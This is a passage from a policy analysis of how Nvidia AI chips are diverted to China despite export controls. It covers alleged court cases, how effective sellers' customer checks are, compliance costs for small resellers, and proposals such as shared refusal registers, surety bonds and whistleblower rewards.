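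The finding looks stronger if "decisive" means the alarm stopped the goods. Of the three alarms that sellers raised, only the one about the Thai end user clearly stopped them. At Super Micro, a senior vice president allegedly worked to get the compliance staff's holds on Company-1 lifted. The hold on Megaspeed lasted, but the same executive allegedly arranged for a Japanese company to place the order.

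He also knew the man behind that order. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reproduces a photograph from the indictment that shows Shao with the executive, Wally Liaw, on a visit to a US manufacturer's office in California in January 2025, about seven weeks before the hold.

The Thai case is the best evidence against Grunewald's finding, because a scheduled compliance review led the server maker to look at who was on the emails. But the server maker put the order on hold only after the chip designer had failed to verify the end user, so a check by a company other than the direct seller also helped stop the sale.

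Some routine checks miss diversion because they have another purpose. Epoch AI cites press reporting on a broker called William, whose $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

### Why the cases are a biased sample

Court cases overstate how often checks fail, because a refused order usually leaves no public record. Suppose diverters place 100 orders in a year, sellers refuse 60, and investigators eventually uncover ten of the 40 that ship. The public would read about those ten failures, but not about the 60 refusals or the other 30 failures. The Thai case is a rare public example of a refusal, known because prosecutors charged the people who had placed the order.

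Prosecutors also favour defendants they can arrest, so American cases tend to involve an American company or somebody who lives in the United States. Even in the Super Micro case, two of the four people charged, Chang of Taiwan and Shao of China, are fugitives. A Malaysian reseller that sells to a Hong Kong trader might break US law without appearing in an American court.

The record is also out of date. Epoch AI notes a long gap between a BIS hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment that made the allegations public. Some schemes that began in 2026 may not become public for a year or more. The cases are useful for learning how a check fails, but not for estimating how often checks fail. Officials could measure the failure rate by placing test orders through invented companies and recording how many sellers accept them.

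### How well each check should work

Without such tests, the effectiveness ratings by Avellar and Grunewald are the most systematic guide available. They had three kinds of adversary in mind:

- well-resourced organisations with links to a state that want restricted computing power
- commercial buyers that use shell companies or intermediaries
- companies set up mainly to broker sales to prohibited destinations

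A "high" rating means the check is difficult for any of the three to evade. "Medium" means it provides real assurance, but a sophisticated adversary can evade it. "Low" means it can flag problems, but a moderately resourced adversary can defeat it alone. All the ratings are judgements. The last column of the table compares them with the known cases.

| Check | Rating | What the cases add |
|---|---|---|
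| Enhanced KYC checks | Medium | Megaspeed's share register led to a Singaporean owner, whatever the truth about who controlled it |
| KYC compliance audits | Medium | No known case has tested one |
| Line-of-business checks | Low | An estate agency's purchase of AI chips looked absurd, but its supplier was allegedly in on the scheme |
| On-site inspections | High | Replica servers apparently got through at least one |

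The inspection rating is the hardest to reconcile with the cases. It is defensible if inspectors follow Avellar and Grunewald's recommendations, which include testing whether the equipment works. An inspection limited to reading labels is much weaker.

The list of adversaries also leaves out the seller's own employees. Prosecutors have accused insiders in both the Super Micro and Taiwan cases, and an insider can weaken almost any check the seller runs. The two medium ratings may therefore be too generous for a company whose sales managers can overrule its compliance staff.

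### How chips leak through lawful sales

Even if nobody at the seller is dishonest, careful companies can supply a diverter because each looks mainly at its own customer. Consider a typical chain:

1. A chip designer sells to a well-known server maker.
2. The server maker sells to a large distributor.
3. The distributor sells to a registered local reseller.
4. The reseller sells to a cloud company that is secretly buying for a customer in China.
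5. The cloud company ships the servers to China without a licence.

The fifth step is illegal. The first three sales can all be lawful, and so can the fourth if it needed no licence and the reseller neither knew of the plan nor avoided learning about it.

Four companies have checked a customer in this example, but only the reseller has checked the cloud company. If the reseller has a 50 percent chance of recognising a front company, the whole chain has a 50 percent chance. Suppose instead that the server maker, the distributor and the reseller all checked the cloud company, each with the same chance of success. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight:

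0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

The real gain would be smaller, because they would see some of the same forged papers. But the Thai order suggests that a second check of the same end user can help.

The order for Megaspeed shows how an extra company can hide who is financing a purchase. A check on the direct customer would have examined a Japanese company. Inquisitr reports that, according to prosecutors, the man financing the purchases owned several businesses, including one that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

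The chain argument explains the largest cases less well, because their chains were short. Super Micro sold directly to Company-1, and Aivres sold directly to Megaspeed's affiliate, so each server maker was dealing with the suspected diverter itself. Those two buyers account for about 90 percent of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list, although the list may omit long chains because they are harder to trace.

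### The case for the sellers

*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Huang defended Nvidia in sworn testimony by saying diversion was difficult to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer". That describes the Chinese recipients in the largest cases fairly well. But the companies suspected of sending them the chips were only two sales away from Nvidia, and Megaspeed was also an official Nvidia cloud partner.

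Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* argues that a manufacturer could track its immediate customers and perhaps the next buyers, but that following every product to its end user would cost too much and might drive away legitimate clients. This is persuasive for single servers that pass through several resellers, but much less so for a $50 million order, where a few days of inquiries would cost a tiny fraction of the price.

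The Justice Department has largely taken Nvidia's side. Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026) reports that the attorney general said the department has no evidence of a crime by Nvidia and called the company a "good corporate citizen". The December indictment does not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

Even if Nvidia committed no crime, its vetting may not work, because a company can follow the law and still fail to notice that a customer is moving its servers. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that some other officials had pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence.

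Nvidia can also point out that it did eventually block Megaspeed. Oreskovic cites a Fortune report in which Huang explains that Megaspeed would not open some boxes, so this may be a case where an inspection worked. Sources disagree on the date. Inquisitr puts Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no-sell" list in June 2025, while Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), based on the transcript of Tim Teter's House interview, reports his testimony that he ordered the block in October 2025. The two dates may refer to different measures. On either date, Megaspeed had already been importing Nvidia's products for more than a year.

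Teter also testified that he told Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the block "right away", while Huang told senators he had only just learned the reason for it. If both accounts are true, Huang went about a year without knowing why Nvidia had cut off one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia.

The small scale of smuggling is little evidence that the checks work. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips make up only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but large cloud companies own most of the rest and had no wish to divert it.

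### Cost, delay and displacement

A check can do some good even if the diverter eventually succeeds. Avellar and Grunewald argue that each check makes diversion more expensive and difficult, and that these effects add up when sellers combine several checks.

Prices in China give a rough idea of the cost. Epoch AI's list includes two brokers for whom it has both the manufacturer's price and the resale price:

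| Chips | Manufacturer's price | Resale price | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | $50 million | $103 million | 106% |
| 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | 28% |

A Chinese company that pays double gets half as many chips for its money, which constrains a large AI project. A markup of 28 percent is more of a nuisance. Sellers' checks don't account for the whole markup, which also reflects scarcity, transport and the brokers' profit. High profits also attract more brokers. In March 2024, soon after the first Thai order failed, one of the men behind it drafted a message promising potential partners "millions of dollars in profits per order", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

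Delaying smugglers matters because chips lose value as newer ones appear, but the checks seem to have done little to delay sales of B200s in China. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reports that several Chinese distributors began selling them in May 2025, only months after Nvidia started shipping its Blackwell generation in volume. The checks had more effect on the Thai scheme, which placed two orders six months apart and apparently received nothing from either.

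The hardest effect to measure is displacement, when a refused buyer goes to another seller or returns under another name. The Thai group came back with a second Thai company, and Megaspeed's alleged middleman turned to a Japanese company. Tom's Hardware reports that Sugon, a blacklisted Chinese company, formed another company, Nettrix, to acquire Nvidia chips.

Suppose that every seller refuses a certain diverter 80 percent of the time, which would be an excellent result. If the diverter approaches five sellers and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts is:

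1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

On average, the diverter would face four refusals before its first success. If each refusal took four months, as the first Thai order did, the delay would be 16 months. But the diverter could avoid most of that delay by approaching all the sellers at once, and they would have no way of knowing unless they shared information with each other.

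## Why the checks are hard for small distributors and resellers

A diverter who approaches several sellers at once needs only one to accept, and a small seller may be the most likely to do so. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) describes two ways smugglers could move chips on a large scale. Shell companies in several countries could place small orders with many distributors, or a few front companies that ran real cloud services could buy in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers, which would vet each buyer more strictly than distributors would.

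Despite the stricter vetting, they expected bulk buying to work better for smugglers. Their central estimates for 2025 were 14,000 chips smuggled through bulk orders and 1,500 through small ones. They also expected smugglers to get 20 percent less computing for their money than ordinary buyers when using small orders, but 3 percent less when buying in bulk, partly because every small order needs its own company and cover story. The forecasts were very uncertain and turned out much too low. Their overall range for 2025 ended at 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI's later central estimates imply about 300,000. But the largest known cases involve server makers, which fits the forecast that more chips would be smuggled through bulk orders. Small sellers may matter most as a second choice for buyers whom a large seller has refused.

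### Fixed costs and few orders

A seller pays for much of its compliance work before it vets any customers, because it needs screening software, someone trained to use it and a lawyer to consult when an answer looks odd. The figures below are illustrative and assume that both companies earn $15,000 on each server.

| | Small reseller | Large distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Servers sold in a year | 20 | 5,000 |
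| Gross profit | $300,000 | $75 million |
| Yearly compliance costs | $60,000 | $1.2 million |
| Compliance cost per server | $3,000 | $240 |
| Share of gross profit | 20% | 1.6% |

The distributor spends 20 times as much in total and still pays less than a tenth as much per server.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of these costs among AI hardware resellers, but research on American banks shows a similar pattern. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 11 banks' spending on anti-money-laundering rules in 2018. The three smallest spent about 2 percent of their operating expenses on compliance, and the three largest spent less than 1 percent. *Scale Matters* (2016), by Dahl, Meyer and Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found a wider gap for banking regulation as a whole. Compliance took 8.7 percent of non-interest expenses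 at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and 2.9 percent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. Examiners check that banks do this work, but a small reseller has no examiner, so it may respond to the same burden by doing less of it.

BIS has estimated that submitting a licence application takes about half an hour. That may be realistic for the form, but tracing the buyer's owner through companies in the British Virgin Islands could take days.

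Small sellers also get little practice at spotting diversion. If one order in 100 were a diversion, a distributor with 1,000 orders a year would receive about ten a year, while a reseller with 15 would receive about one every six or seven years. The reseller's staff might never knowingly see a false end-user certificate, so they would have nothing to compare a suspicious one with.

### What a site visit costs

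Suppose a reseller earns 5 percent, or $15,000, on a $300,000 server. Sending somebody to inspect the data centre for $5,000 would use up a third of that profit. On an order of 100 servers, the same visit would cost a third of 1 percent of the profit.

The table adds prices from two real orders: the purchase order for 232 servers in the Thai case, and Hsu's order from Lenovo, which The Wire China put at $55.6 million for 300 baseboards. The 5 percent margin and the cost of the visit are still assumptions.

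| Order | Price per unit | Profit at 5% | Share taken by a $5,000 visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server (illustration) | $300,000 | $15,000 | 33% |
| One server at the Thai order's price | $266,000 | $13,300 | 38% |
| One baseboard at the Lenovo order's price | $185,000 | $9,300 | 54% |
| 100 servers (illustration) | $300,000 | $1.5 million | 0.3% |

A margin of 5 percent seems a reasonable guess. TD Synnex, one of the largest distributors, reported a gross margin of about 7 percent for its 2024 financial year and kept about 2 percent after operating costs. At 2 percent, a $300,000 server earns $6,000, and the visit costs most of that. A small reseller may earn more if it also charges for installation and support.

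BIS calls site visits a "best practice" and accepts an independent auditor as an alternative, so a reseller can lawfully skip the visit for one server. It could also charge the buyer for a visit. Adding $5,000 to a $300,000 server raises the price by 1.7 percent, which few buyers would mind if every seller did the same. But a competitor who skips the visit can charge less, and an honest customer has no particular reason to prefer the careful seller.

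### Answers that a small seller cannot get

Much of the necessary information is in records that a five-person company can't read or afford. A customer may be owned through a Chinese company whose filings are in Chinese, on a data service that limits foreign access. Commercial platforms can help, but a firm that sells 20 servers a year will struggle to justify a subscription designed for banks and multinationals.

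A reseller can ask the customer for information, but it has little bargaining power. Nvidia can insist on answers from a cloud company that wants its newest chips. But if a reseller asks for a certified share register, six months of bank statements and a list of tenants, the customer may buy elsewhere. A refusal is a red flag, but the reseller may struggle to tell an evasive customer from an honest one with a faster offer.

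A distributor also needs the end user's name to check it, but a reseller may withhold the name for fear that the distributor will sell to that customer directly. Many hardware makers run "deal registration" schemes, in which a reseller names its customer in exchange for some protection from competitors. These schemes exist to settle who gets the sale, so the named customer may be another intermediary.

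Large companies also lose track of their goods further down the supply chain, but they can write reporting duties into their resellers' contracts. Small resellers usually sign the contract they are given, without adding such terms.

### When one order is worth two years' profit

The reseller in the illustration earns $300,000 in an ordinary year. An order for 40 servers would bring in $600,000 before costs. If the owner has doubts about the end user, refusing the order means giving up a definite sum, large enough to hire staff or clear debts, because of a suspicion that may be mistaken.

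In a large company, staff who didn't make the sale can put a shipment on hold, as Super Micro's compliance staff did. In a five-person firm, the owner often finds the customer, negotiates the price, checks the papers and keeps the profit. Even an honest owner in that position can accept a weak explanation for a large order by asking one fewer question than they would about a small one.

### Fines larger than the company

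The law is supposed to counter this temptation, but its financial penalties work poorly on companies with few assets. BIS could seek up to $24 million for an unlicensed sale of 40 servers at $300,000 each. Suppose the reseller has $1 million in assets, and that the owner thinks only about money. If BIS could collect the whole fine, the $600,000 profit would be a bad bet as soon as the chance of punishment passed 2.5 percent:

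$600,000 ÷ $24 million = 2.5%

But the company can lose only what it has, namely its assets and the profit from the sale. The sale then remains a good bet until the chance of punishment reaches 37.5 percent:

$600,000 ÷ ($600,000 + $1 million) = 37.5%

Raising the maximum fine to $100 million would leave the second figure unchanged, because a fine of $1.6 million already bankrupts the company.

*Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, likewise argues that small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia may be unable to pay a fine that fits even a moderate diversion, and that collecting it may require negotiations with a foreign government. Large penalties are also rare. According to the brief, civil and criminal export penalties since the 2011 fiscal year have totalled $29 million in the median year across all goods and companies, only a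 little more than the maximum penalty for this one sale.

Prison is harder to avoid through bankruptcy than a fine is, but prosecutors must prove that the seller acted wilfully and bring the defendant before an American court. They are also less likely to hear about a small foreign seller. If a reseller in Kuala Lumpur sells ten servers to a company across town, no customs officer sees the sale, and the servers may later be exported under another company's name.

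A foreign company can still have a lot to lose from US enforcement. IAPS notes that many have US assets, have American business partners or need the US financial system. A reseller that depends on American chips has such a partner. The threat is weakest against a company set up to make a handful of sales and then be abandoned.

### The Alabama supplier

Janford Realtor, the sham estate agency in Tampa, got some of its chips from a small American seller. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that Brian Raymond, of Huntsville, Alabama, supplied them through his electronics company, knowing they were for illegal export. The indictment describes him as chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips, according to Gerut's *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle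 hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (2025).

Janford paid the company nearly $2 million, according to the indictment as quoted in techyes' *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*, a copy of a Verge report. That is about half of the $3.89 million the conspirators allegedly received by wire from China. Prosecutors count two completed exports and two that the authorities stopped. The stopped shipments involved 50 H200 chips and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The indictment charges one of Janford's owners with four export violations and Raymond with two, which suggests that prosecutors tie him to only some of the shipments.

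Axelbank (2026), in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, reports that a Tampa man who had used the fake estate office pleaded guilty to export violations on 8 December 2026. His plea makes it much more certain that the scheme existed but does not establish what Raymond knew. Gerut mentions a second, unnamed American company that sold chips to the group. Its staff may have known as much as Raymond allegedly did, or nothing.

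### The Massachusetts retailer

The evidence about the Massachusetts company is much thinner and comes from Operation Gatekeeper, the case of the relabelled chips. O'Neill (2025) reports in *Criminal Complaint*, the sworn statement of a BIS special agent, that agents at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025 found servers with A100 baseboards on some newly delivered pallets. The only paperwork showing where the goods had come from was one invoice and two bills of lading, shipping documents that identify the sender and the destination.

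Both bills of lading, which came from discarded packaging, named a Massachusetts retailer of Nvidia chips as the seller and the New Jersey warehouse as the destination. The complaint doesn't accuse the retailer of anything, and it doesn't identify who placed the order or which of the detained goods the retailer had sold. The agents took away about $30 million worth of equipment, including 91 H200 baseboards, and most of it may have come from other sellers.

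The delivery address alone might have been reason enough to ask about the order, because BIS considers a shipping company's premises a poor address for an end user. But honest buyers also send servers to warehouses, such as when they are waiting for a data centre to open. The retailer may have asked and received a convincing answer. It may also have sold to another American reseller that chose the address.

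A second complaint in the case shows how such an answer could be prepared. The Department of Justice quotes messages sent in June 2025, after BIS had detained the goods, that discuss redoing the compliance papers for an American supplier. One suggestion was to list the H200 cards' end use as stock for maintenance services within the United States. A seller who received that form would see a domestic customer and no reason to apply for a licence.

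Simple arithmetic would make the story look strange. The group's notes mention 100 H200 cards. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year found at the American supercomputing centre, 100 spares would last a year for a fleet of about 22,000 chips:

100 ÷ 0.0045 ≈ 22,000

A seller could ask which data centre had a fleet that size. According to the complaint, members of the scheme recognised that one company in their paperwork was a shell that would not survive close scrutiny by BIS, and they discussed building it a simple website, so checking for a website would have been a poor test. Agents learned more about another company in the scheme by visiting its Colorado address, a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

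### Deceived, careless or involved

These cases matter for deciding how to help small sellers, because a seller can supply a diverter in three quite different ways:

- **The customer deceives it.** The seller asks sensible questions and receives false answers that it can't disprove. Better records, or a second company that checks the end user, could change the outcome.
- **It is careless.** The seller never asks, or it notices something odd and ships anyway. Cheap tools, a short checklist and a realistic chance of punishment could help.
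- **It takes part.** The seller knows the real destination and may help to write the false papers. Giving it better screening software would at most tell it which names to keep off the order.

Hsu, the Texas businessman in Operation Gatekeeper, admitted taking part. Prosecutors accuse Raymond of doing the same, along with English, who ran the Georgia reseller in the Thai case. Nothing public shows whether the Massachusetts retailer took part. To find out, investigators would need its emails, the buyer's end-user statement and a record of who paid.

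The court cases are not good evidence that most small sellers who supply diverters are criminals. Prosecutors have to prove wilfulness, so careless sellers, who could be the largest group, rarely become defendants, and a deceived seller may appear only as an unnamed company in someone else's case.

### What favours a small seller

Some small sellers risk more than fines if they are careless, because they depend on a few suppliers that can act against them on suspicion, without proving anything in court. Dell told Reuters in 2024 that it would take action against distributors and resellers that broke export rules, up to ending the relationship, according to TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions*.

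In the earlier example, suppose that the distributor would also refuse to supply the owner again under any company name, and that this would cost five years of profit at $300,000 a year. The point at which the sale becomes a bad bet falls by almost half:

$600,000 ÷ ($600,000 + $1 million + $1.5 million) ≈ 19%

Reputation can also matter outside the supplier relationship. Gerut reports that Corvex, an AI cloud company, withdrew a job offer to Raymond after the charges. Still, English allegedly placed a false order with the same server maker whose partnership he was afraid of losing. The threat of losing a contract seems most useful against carelessness, because people who don't expect to be caught have less reason to fear it.

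Small sellers also know their local area. A reseller in Penang may know which industrial estates have enough power for a data centre, read company filings in both Malay and Chinese, and have met the landlord. A site visit might take that reseller half a day and a tank of petrol, instead of $5,000 for flights and a hotel. A distant compliance office could take weeks to find out that an address belongs to a furniture showroom rather than a data centre.

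Being nearby helps only if somebody acts on what they see. In the New Jersey case, the logistics company's representative had watched workers open boxes marked "Nvidia" and had taken photographs, according to O'Neill. The orders the company received listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. The representative gave agents useful information in a May 2025 interview, but the company had already passed earlier shipments along by then. A local reseller may also be reluctant to question a regular customer, especially one it knows socially.

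### A minimum set of checks for five people

A five-person reseller can check most single-server orders reasonably well without buying software. The times in the table are estimates for a straightforward customer.

| Check | Time | When to stop the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Search the free US Consolidated Screening List for the buyer, end user, directors, owners and addresses | 20 minutes | A match that the customer can't explain with a document |
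| Order registry extracts directly and check the company's age, former names and shareholders | 30 minutes, plus a small fee | The customer won't identify its ultimate parent |
| Obtain the business licence and an end-user certificate, and compare them with the order | 30 minutes | The end user has no name, address or believable use for the chips |
| Call the end user on a number found independently | 30 minutes | Nobody there knows about the order |
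| Ask the data centre whether it has the power, cooling and space, and whether the end user may operate there | 1 hour | The data centre can't or won't confirm |
| Check the payer's name, repeat the list search before shipping and save a note of the decision | 20 minutes | An unrelated company has paid |

The checks take a little over three hours in total. At $50 an hour, plus $20 for extracts, they cost about $180, or 1.2 percent of the $15,000 profit on one server. A complicated ownership chain would take longer to check, but the reseller can require the customer to supply the documents and decline the order if they don't arrive.

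The phone call is probably the best value for its price because it could expose an invented end user. The list search is worth doing because it is free and skipping it would be hard to defend, though most front companies will pass it. None of the six checks would reliably have stopped a scheme like the Super Micro one, in which the buyer's own executives allegedly took part.

Larger orders need stricter rules, and the owner should write them before a tempting order arrives. The limits here are suggestions:

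| Servers for one customer in 12 months | What the reseller requires |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | All six basic checks |
| 3 to 10 | A visit by its own staff, or a live video tour if the site is far away |
| 11 to 40 | A visit, ownership traced to the ultimate parent, proof of funds and delivery in stages |
| More than 40 | Refusal, unless the distributor or server maker also checks the end user |

Each row adds to the requirements above it. Someone who earns no commission on the sale should approve any order of more than two servers. In a very small company that might be the bookkeeper, who will at least notice a payment from an unfamiliar party.

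The limits apply to a 12-month total because a customer could otherwise order two servers every month and never face a visit. But each reseller can count only its own sales, so a customer that splits its order among enough resellers can stay in the first row at all of them.

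## Proposals to support small sellers or bypass them

If a customer splits its purchase among ten resellers, only someone who can see all of their orders will notice. Avellar and Grunewald would let BIS see them through an online compliance platform, where sellers would file a standard report on each customer. Other proposals would hold large suppliers responsible for their resellers, raise the cost of diversion, or keep small sellers out of large deals.

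### Standard forms and accredited screening

The reports would follow a fixed, machine-readable format. Each would cover the customer's identity, owners and affiliates, the sites where the chips will run, the intended use, the results of list searches and any red flags, and end with a rating of low, medium or high risk. BIS's software would compare the reports with licences and shipment records and flag duplicates or mismatches, such as a report for the wrong building. BIS officers would then review every high-risk report.

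In the earlier example, ten resellers each sell 40 servers for the same one-megawatt building. Each report would look fine on its own, but the 400 servers together would need about 5.3 megawatts with cooling. Avellar and Grunewald don't mention this calculation, but it would be easy to add to the checks they describe.

BIS would fund the platform, and sellers would pay for their own screening. A small reseller could buy single reports from a BIS-accredited screening service instead of subscribing to an ownership database. At a hypothetical price of $200, a report would take 1.3 percent of the $15,000 profit on one server. A distributor could also buy one subscription and run the searches for all its resellers.

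One objection to the platform is that BIS has little money and old technology. Avellar and Grunewald reply that software, including large language models, could do much of the document review. The platform would also miss unreported sales. US export filings cover goods leaving the United States, so BIS would have no filing to compare if a server were shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and resold in Kuala Lumpur. The November 2026 rule generally requires a licence for that sale, but a reseller willing to sell without a licence won't file a report either. Chip makers' lists of serial numbers and first buyers would help fill this gap.

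BIS would also have to decide how much a clean report protects the seller from penalties. If it protected them fully, resellers would favour whichever service cleared the most customers, but without any protection they would be paying for a report and still bearing all the risk. A reasonable compromise would be to treat the report as evidence of care when setting a fine, and to test the services regularly with invented front companies.

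### Sharing the names of refused customers

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information as US banks do, because a customer could otherwise spread prohibited work across several of them. Similarly, a buyer refused by one hardware seller can try another.

In the earlier example, five sellers each refused a diverter 80 percent of the time, and the diverter still had a 67 percent chance of finding one that accepted. Suppose that the sellers share refusals, and that a warning raises each later seller's chance of refusing to 95 percent. If the diverter approaches them one at a time under the same name, its chance of success falls by about half:

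1 − 0.8 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 35%

The Megaspeed case shows how a warning might have helped. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed about four months before the earlier of the two dates given for Nvidia's block. At its average rate of sales, Aivres sold Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate about $1.1 billion worth of servers in those four months. Aivres might have ignored a warning, but it would have had a harder time claiming later that it had no reason to ask questions.

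Competition law limits what sellers can do together. If rival distributors agree to refuse a customer, they risk an illegal boycott under the US Sherman Act. Sharing facts and letting each company decide for itself is safer. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court ruled that a similar arrangement was a lawful way to prevent fraud. Cement manufacturers had shared contract details to catch building contractors who ordered the full amount of cement for one job from several manufacturers at once. Courts have been much stricter with competitors that exchange prices, so a register of refused chip buyers should leave out prices and margins.

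Privacy law restricts the sharing of company names and registration numbers less than the sharing of personal data. But a useful entry would name directors and owners, because a diverter who has been refused can return with a new company, as the group behind the Thai orders allegedly did. The European Union, Singapore and Malaysia all restrict the disclosure of personal data and its transfer abroad, and generally let people see and correct what an organisation holds about them. A customer might also sue for defamation. The law on information sharing between banks protects participating banks from liability, and Congress would probably have to give hardware sellers similar protection before many of them took part.

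The best argument against a shared register is that most flagged customers are honest. Of the 58 orders flagged in the earlier example, about 50 were false alarms. An honest start-up that is mistakenly refused now loses one supplier, but if sellers shared the refusal, it could be shut out of the whole market. Sellers could reduce the harm by recording only red flags that the customer failed to explain, stating the reason, deleting entries after a year or two and letting the customer reply.

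BIS could avoid much of the legal difficulty by acting as the go-between. It already sends some companies "red flag letters" about particular customers. A reseller could report a refused sale to BIS, which could investigate and then warn other sellers, so competitors would not have to talk to each other. But this would be slow unless BIS had enough staff to read the reports.

### Contracts that require resellers to check

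Chip designers, server makers and distributors can use their contracts to demand more from resellers without a new law. Some already do. Examples include the certification in the Thai case, Dell's warning to its resellers and EMARQUE's disclosure form. But a signed statement is reliable only if the signer is honest. Stronger terms would let the supplier check the reseller's claims itself.

| Term | What it would allow on an order for 40 servers | How it could fail |
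|---|---|---|
| The reseller names the end user before shipment | The distributor calls the end user and the data centre | The end user is part of the scheme |
| The reseller puts the same duties in its own sales contracts | The end user has to give notice before moving a server | The distributor may be unable to enforce a contract it didn't sign |
| The distributor may audit the reseller's customer files | An auditor sees which questions the reseller asked | The reseller invents the answers |
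| The distributor may inspect the site at short notice | An inspector switches on ten servers | The servers have already left |
| The reseller refuses anyone on the chip designer's "no-sell" list | A blocked customer can't simply change supplier | The customer uses a new name |

The distributor would pay for most of this, which it can afford on large orders. For a single server, a phone call is more realistic than a visit.

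The last term could also partly replace a shared register, with less legal risk. US competition law generally gives a single supplier much more freedom than a group of rivals to choose whom it deals with and to set terms for its resellers. If Nvidia had told its server makers and distributors about its block on Megaspeed, and its contracts had required them to respect it, any of them that supplied the products Megaspeed continued to import would have breached its contract.

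Resellers may fear that if they name their customers, the distributor will sell to those customers directly. To reassure them, the distributor could have the names sent to an outside firm, or to a compliance office that doesn't share them with sales staff, and agree to pay damages if its sales staff use them.

A less respectable reason for suppliers to hesitate is that learning who the end user is may give a distributor the knowledge that makes it liable. This reason was stronger before BIS published its May 2025 guidance, and a distributor that still prefers not to know is close to self-blinding. Competition is a harder problem, because a distributor with strict terms may lose resellers to one with lax terms. Strict terms would therefore work best if Nvidia required them of everyone who wants its newest chips.

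### Bonds that a diverter would forfeit

A small company can ignore a fine it could never pay. A surety bond would secure the money before the sale. The buyer would pay a premium to a surety company, usually an insurer, which would promise to pay BIS a fixed sum if the servers were diverted. The surety could then try to recover the money from the buyer. US customs already uses bonds to guarantee import duties.

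To deter someone who cares only about profit, the bond must be at least the gain from diversion divided by the chance of detection. Epoch AI's two examples of resale markups were 28 and 106 percent. On $12 million of servers, those markups would produce a gain of $3.4 million to $12.7 million, before the smuggler's other costs.

| Chance that someone detects the diversion | Bond needed at a 28% markup | Bond needed at a 106% markup |
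|---|---|---|
| 25% | $13.4 million | $51 million |
| 95% | $3.5 million | $13.4 million |

The first row uses Epoch AI's central assumption about the share of diversion that investigators and journalists notice, and the second uses the target for random inspections. Without inspections, the bond would have to exceed the price of the servers, but inspections could make it small enough for some buyers to afford.

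The bond deters the buyer only if the buyer's own money is at risk. A front company with no assets loses nothing when the surety pays, so a sensible surety would demand cash as security or refuse to issue the bond. The main attraction of the idea is that the surety, which has its own money at stake and earns no commission from the sale, would investigate the buyer.

An honest start-up might fail the surety's test too. Its investors or future tenants could then guarantee the bond, and BIS could release part of it each time an inspector found the servers running. A surety will fight a claim that rests on disputed intelligence about a data centre in China, so the contract would also need a trigger that is easier to prove than diversion. The trigger could be failure to produce a named server within 48 hours without proof of fire or theft.

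### Rewards for whistleblowers

Somebody at a dishonest reseller usually knows where the servers went, perhaps the bookkeeper, the driver or the warehouse worker who changed the labels. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people for reporting violations to BIS. The text the Senate passed, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), sets the reward at 10 to 30 percent of the fine the government collects. Foreigners could claim it, and anyone could report anonymously, although BIS could require a name before paying. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation.

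*A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) bases its proposal on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Grunewald describes how insiders exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. The firm paid $415 million, and three whistleblowers shared $83 million. By mid-2025, the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion in rewards. Grunewald reports that the limited research on the programme suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reporting and led companies to strengthen their compliance.

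Fines on violators would fund the rewards. Under the Senate's text, however, only fines that result from a whistleblower's information enter the reward fund, so BIS would have to pay the start-up costs from its existing budget. Grunewald's argument that the penalties BIS already collects could start the programme therefore does not hold under this text.

Small foreign resellers are a weak point of the reward scheme, as Grunewald acknowledges. In the example of 40 servers sold without a licence, a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the $24 million maximum fine would be $2.4 million to $7.2 million. But the reseller has only $1.6 million, including its profit from the sale, so the reward would be $160,000 to $480,000. That is still many years' pay for a warehouse worker in Malaysia, though the worker gets nothing if BIS can't collect from a company in Kuala Lumpur. Grunewald replies that many violators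 are large or have a stake in the United States. An earlier version of the bill, described by IAPS, paid rewards only for penalties above $1 million. The Senate dropped that threshold, which makes the bill more useful against small sellers.

The bill also offers less to people whose job is to look for diversion. It generally bars rewards for information that someone obtained through compliance or internal audit work. It makes exceptions if the person reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that reporting was necessary to prevent significant financial harm, or if 120 days have passed since they told a supervisor or senior compliance officer. The rule encourages staff to report problems internally first, but 120 days is a long time to wait. In the Super Micro case, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers were allegedly diverted in three weeks.

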